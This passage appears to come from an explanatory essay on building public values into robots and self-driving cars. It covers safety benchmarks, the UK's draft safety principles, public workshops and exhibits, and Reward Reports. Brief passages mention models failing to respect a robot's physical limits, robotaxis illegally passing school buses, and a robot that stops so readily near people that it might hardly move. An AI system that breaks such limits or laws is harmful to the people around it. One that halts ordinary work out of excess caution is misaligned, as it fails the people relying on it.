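Later tests come closer to what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and adds video. It also tests whether a model stays within the limits of a particular robot, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kg. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models assessed danger better from text than from video, none reasoned adequately about a particular robot's limits, and the smaller models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones in data centres. This last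 result matters because a robot may not have time to wait for a data centre to respond.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model directing a robot enforces safety limits, watches its surroundings, recognises what is physically possible and asks people when unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume only once the area was clear. This behaviour suits a factory, but in a busy hospital corridor the robot might hardly ever move.

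Recognising a bad instruction is also easier than acting safely for several minutes. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following do not adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark, published that November, has 1,092 tasks set in a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. A robotaxi near a school bus needs to act safely over time, because it must stay stopped after recognising the bus.

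*ARC* points out that no benchmark of this kind settles what a robot may do in a particular building. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. A constitution belongs to the semantic layer, which deals with the meaning of a situation. If the model misjudges the situation, physical and operational safeguards have to stop the arm.

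### The UK's Statement of Safety Principles

The United Kingdom is writing its principles for self-driving vehicles before it has any large fleets. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement will guide decisions on which vehicles may drive themselves in Great Britain, as well as the government's yearly assessment of the fleet. Under the Act's two aims, the vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make roads safer.

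The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation has ten principles. Vehicles should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- stay under control
- anticipate hazards
- adapt to the road and weather
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for all
- interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk
- respond to the emergency services
- stay within their operating limits
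- suit the territory where they drive

School buses illustrate the last of these. American law generally requires drivers to stop for a loading school bus, but under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should pass slowly and carefully. A car trained in Texas might therefore stop in Britain when the drivers behind it expect it to keep moving.

The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical target, such as a percentage by which collisions must be lower than for human drivers. The department gives good reasons for this. British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results, crash records are incomplete, and casualty figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. But somebody still has to turn the principles into tests. Some can use existing numbers, such as the Highway Code's advice to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at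 up to 30 miles an hour. Others, such as "Respond to hazards proactively", need much more work before an examiner can assess them.

Of the draft's principles, the one on safety for all comes closest to Rahwan's bargain over who gains and who loses. Suppose self-driving cars cut injuries among car occupants from 100 to 40 a year on some roads but raise injuries among cyclists from 10 to 12. Total injuries fall by more than half, but the principle's heading seems to forbid this because safety has not improved for all. The text beneath it might allow it, since it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Parliament should decide whether such a trade-off is allowed before manufacturers have to interpret the principle themselves.

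In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report that their law firm also objects to the wording because vehicles need only "seek to" minimise risk, and because being "considerate" around vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The Act requires the minister to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety. The Department for Transport began with an open call for evidence in summer 2025. Its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), counts 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. The respondents included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no university and no disability group. Some respondents thought the careful and competent standard was too low for machines that never tire, while others worried that a higher one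 would delay the benefits, and the department kept the standard.

It also paid for six public workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood it meant better than average. Rural participants emphasised speed and poor visibility, while urban participants emphasised pedestrians. Participants overall wanted government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted evidence directly from manufacturers.

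The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In October, the department had not finished analysing the responses, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). TechUK, which represents technology companies, supports the standard and the focus on behaviour but wants more guidance on how officials will apply them.

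### Ways of asking the public

A workshop gives participants time to learn about a subject but reaches few people. An exhibit in a public place can reach people who would never sign up for a workshop. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026), researchers put four dilemmas on posters in a busy part of Karlsruhe, Germany, during a five-day event. Without a researcher supervising them, passers-by chose what a robot should do and wrote the consequences on a coloured note.

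| Dilemma | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road while the parents are occupied | Stop the child at once | Tell the parents |
| An elderly woman struggles to find change at a busy checkout | Help her pay | Ask other customers to help |
| Two children fight at school with no staff in sight | Separate them | Call a teacher |
| A young woman and an elderly man both need urgent care, and resources are scarce | Decide who goes first | Wait for a doctor |

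Visitors left 65 notes. Many wanted the robot to immediately stop the child running into traffic. They were more hesitant about the school fight, where they suggested watching, giving a verbal warning or fetching an adult. On the hospital dilemma, some insisted that all lives are equal, and several rejected any decision by a robot. A few proposed criteria such as a patient's contribution to society or family role. Across the dilemmas, people worried that relying on robots would make them lazy, though some welcomed help for people who are disabled or overloaded.

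The exhibit cannot show how common these views are. Visitors did not use the colours consistently, so Mital and colleagues could not count the choices. They also collected no demographic data and could not ask anyone to explain a note.

The robots on the posters also could not have carried out some of the options. Pepper, the robot in the traffic dilemma, is about 1.2 metres tall and moves slowly on wheels, so it could hardly catch a running child. NAO, which was supposed to separate the fighting children, is less than 60 cm tall. Visitors' answers are useful evidence of what they value, but an engineer could not make these robots act on them.

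Online dilemmas reach far more people. Rahwan and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. Rahwan also suggests analysing social media to track reactions to robots' mistakes. Both methods over-represent people who seek out the subject or like to post about it, a weakness they share with the Chicago ward survey.

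People who have just used a robot give more practical answers. In *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025) had 35 people, mostly staff and students, try a robot receptionist at a Norwegian university college. About 80% were positive about its physical safety, but only 61% about its accessibility. Participants noted that the screen was at a difficult height for wheelchair users and that the robot had no speech input, and an engineer could quickly turn either complaint into a requirement.

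### Who chooses the values, and which ones

If nobody consults the public, designers rely on their own assumptions. For *Robots in society, society in robots*, Šabanović interviewed 40 robotics researchers in Japan and the United States between 2005 and 2007. The dominant view in the field was that technology drives progress and society adapts to it. Researchers treated future users as people to study and gave them no say in what robots should be for. Šabanović argues that designers make social choices every day, whether or not they notice.

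Handing every choice to the public would not work either. Rahwan quotes the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who warned that ordinary people cannot inform themselves about every question of policy. Rahwan accepts much of this but argues that experts cannot dictate what a society should value. The public and experts can have separate roles. The public, through its representatives, can decide whether cyclists may bear more risk so that passengers bear less, and engineers can then work out the braking distances. Van Lier and colleagues' staged scheme divides authority in a similar way.

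Governments also disagree about whether the local or national public should choose. In autumn 2026, a London Assembly committee asked what problems London wanted self-driving passenger services to solve. TechUK welcomed the question but said local consent works best when it follows the national framework. That is right for braking and hazard detection, because a pedestrian in Leeds needs the same protection as one in London. But whether robotaxis should compete with buses for road space is a local question that a national safety standard cannot settle.

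Even a perfectly representative survey might produce values that a government should refuse to build into robots. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people tended to spare the young over the old, though the strength of this preference varied between countries. A German government ethics commission had already ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. Some of the notes in Karlsruhe raised the same problem, since many people would find a robot that ranked patients by their contribution to society repugnant, no matter how many others voted for it.

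People's answers also depend on the role they imagine. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. A manufacturer surveying its customers and a parliament surveying its citizens will therefore get different answers.

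One reply is to fix certain rights first and allow bargaining only over what remains. The philosopher Derek Leben offers another, an algorithm based on John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position. On this view, someone who could be either the passenger or the pedestrian would choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose swerving gives each a 10% risk of death, while braking gives the passenger 1% and the pedestrian 15%. Braking has the lower total risk, 16% against 20%, but Leben's method would choose swerving because neither person's risk exceeds 10%.

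This protects pedestrians from carrying most of the risk for passengers' benefit, but it can allow many more deaths overall to make the worst-placed person slightly safer. Philosophers still disagree about this trade-off, so choosing a method means choosing between values. An elected body should make that choice openly, and courts should be able to review it.

### When values change

People's views of robots can change once they have encountered one. In a British trial of self-driving vehicles reported by DG Cities, a research consultancy, the share of participants who agreed that such vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before the trial to 83.6% afterwards. But only 29.9% agreed in the same organisation's national survey, so the trial had mainly attracted people who were already keen. The results show that a ride can reassure enthusiasts, but they provide little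 evidence about sceptics.

Rahwan notes that technology can change what people accept, as smartphones did with privacy. This creates an incentive to deploy a robot before consulting people, because they may get used to one they would have refused. A requirement can also become outdated without anyone breaking it. A fixed review date helps with both problems, provided reviewers can find out what the robot was supposed to do and why.

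Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports for this purpose in 2022. Documentation for a machine-learning model usually describes it at one moment. A Reward Report is a living document for a system that keeps changing after release. Its developers record:

- what the system optimises, and why they chose that objective
- who has a stake in it, and who can question or change it
- how they built the objective in and what they measure
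- what effects they expect, and what should trigger a review
- every significant revision, with the reason for it

The proposal includes worked examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. None is a robot in commercial service, although the traffic example comes close.

Suppose Waymo had kept such a report in August 2025. In the entry for the new release, engineers might have recorded that the release changed how cars predict other road users' behaviour, that they expected no effect near school buses, and that any illegal pass would trigger a review. Writing down the assumption about school buses would have prompted somebody to check it. The Austin school district could also have asked to see the entry instead of relying on an assurance that updates were in place.

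Developers write Reward Reports themselves, so the reports may be incomplete or flattering, and they give outsiders no power to change the objective. They also record the objective that engineers intended, but a learned policy may behave differently. The reports would be most useful if regulators had the right to see them and compare them with incident data.

### What resists encoding

Participants in the British workshops described careful driving partly in terms of common sense and intuition, which have no unit of measurement. Dignity has no unit of measurement either. A care robot can keep its distance, lower its voice and wait for permission, and still treat someone as an object to be moved.

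Designers often respond by finding behaviours that usually go with the value, as the British draft does. This makes testing possible, but a manufacturer may then aim for the behaviours and forget the reason for them. Showing people recordings of the robot and asking whether it behaved respectfully would reveal some of these failures. Written constitutions are another partial solution because a language model can apply "respect the privacy of others" to a situation its designers never listed. However, the best ASIMOV score suggests that the model's judgement needs supervision.

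The visitors in Karlsruhe suggested leaving some decisions to people. A robot could act at once in a clear emergency, call a teacher when children might be fighting or just playing, and wait for a doctor when it would have to choose between patients' lives. This rule is workable and much easier to encode than fairness between patients, but it requires the robot to recognise which situation it is in and someone to be available when it calls. In a school with no staff in sight, the robot may need a default, such as giving a loud warning while it waits.

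### Whether public input has changed a robot

People who could speak directly to a robot's developers have clearly changed how it behaves, as the children in the German clinic and the fitness instructor did.

The evidence is much weaker for the wider public. Mital and colleagues do not describe any robot that changed because of the notes. The British workshops may have influenced the draft Statement, which describes good driving as a set of behaviours, as participants did. But most respondents to the earlier call for evidence had done the same, so the workshops may only have confirmed the department's plan. No vehicle has yet had to meet the final principles.

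A related consultation, on permits for self-driving passenger services, led the government to change one rule in the regulations, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). The change widened the range of information that can be shared with emergency responders, so that they know how to deal with the vehicles. This could help a firefighter at a crash, but it does not alter how any vehicle drives.

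The clearest example involves a chatbot. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The first model showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the second. Because the researchers trained both models, they could attribute the difference to the principles.

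A similar test on robots needs only one fleet. If Parliament strengthened the wording on cyclists, the department could measure how much room self-driving cars left cyclists when overtaking them, both before and after manufacturers responded. It could publish the result in its yearly assessment of the fleet, with the software versions and the date of each change.
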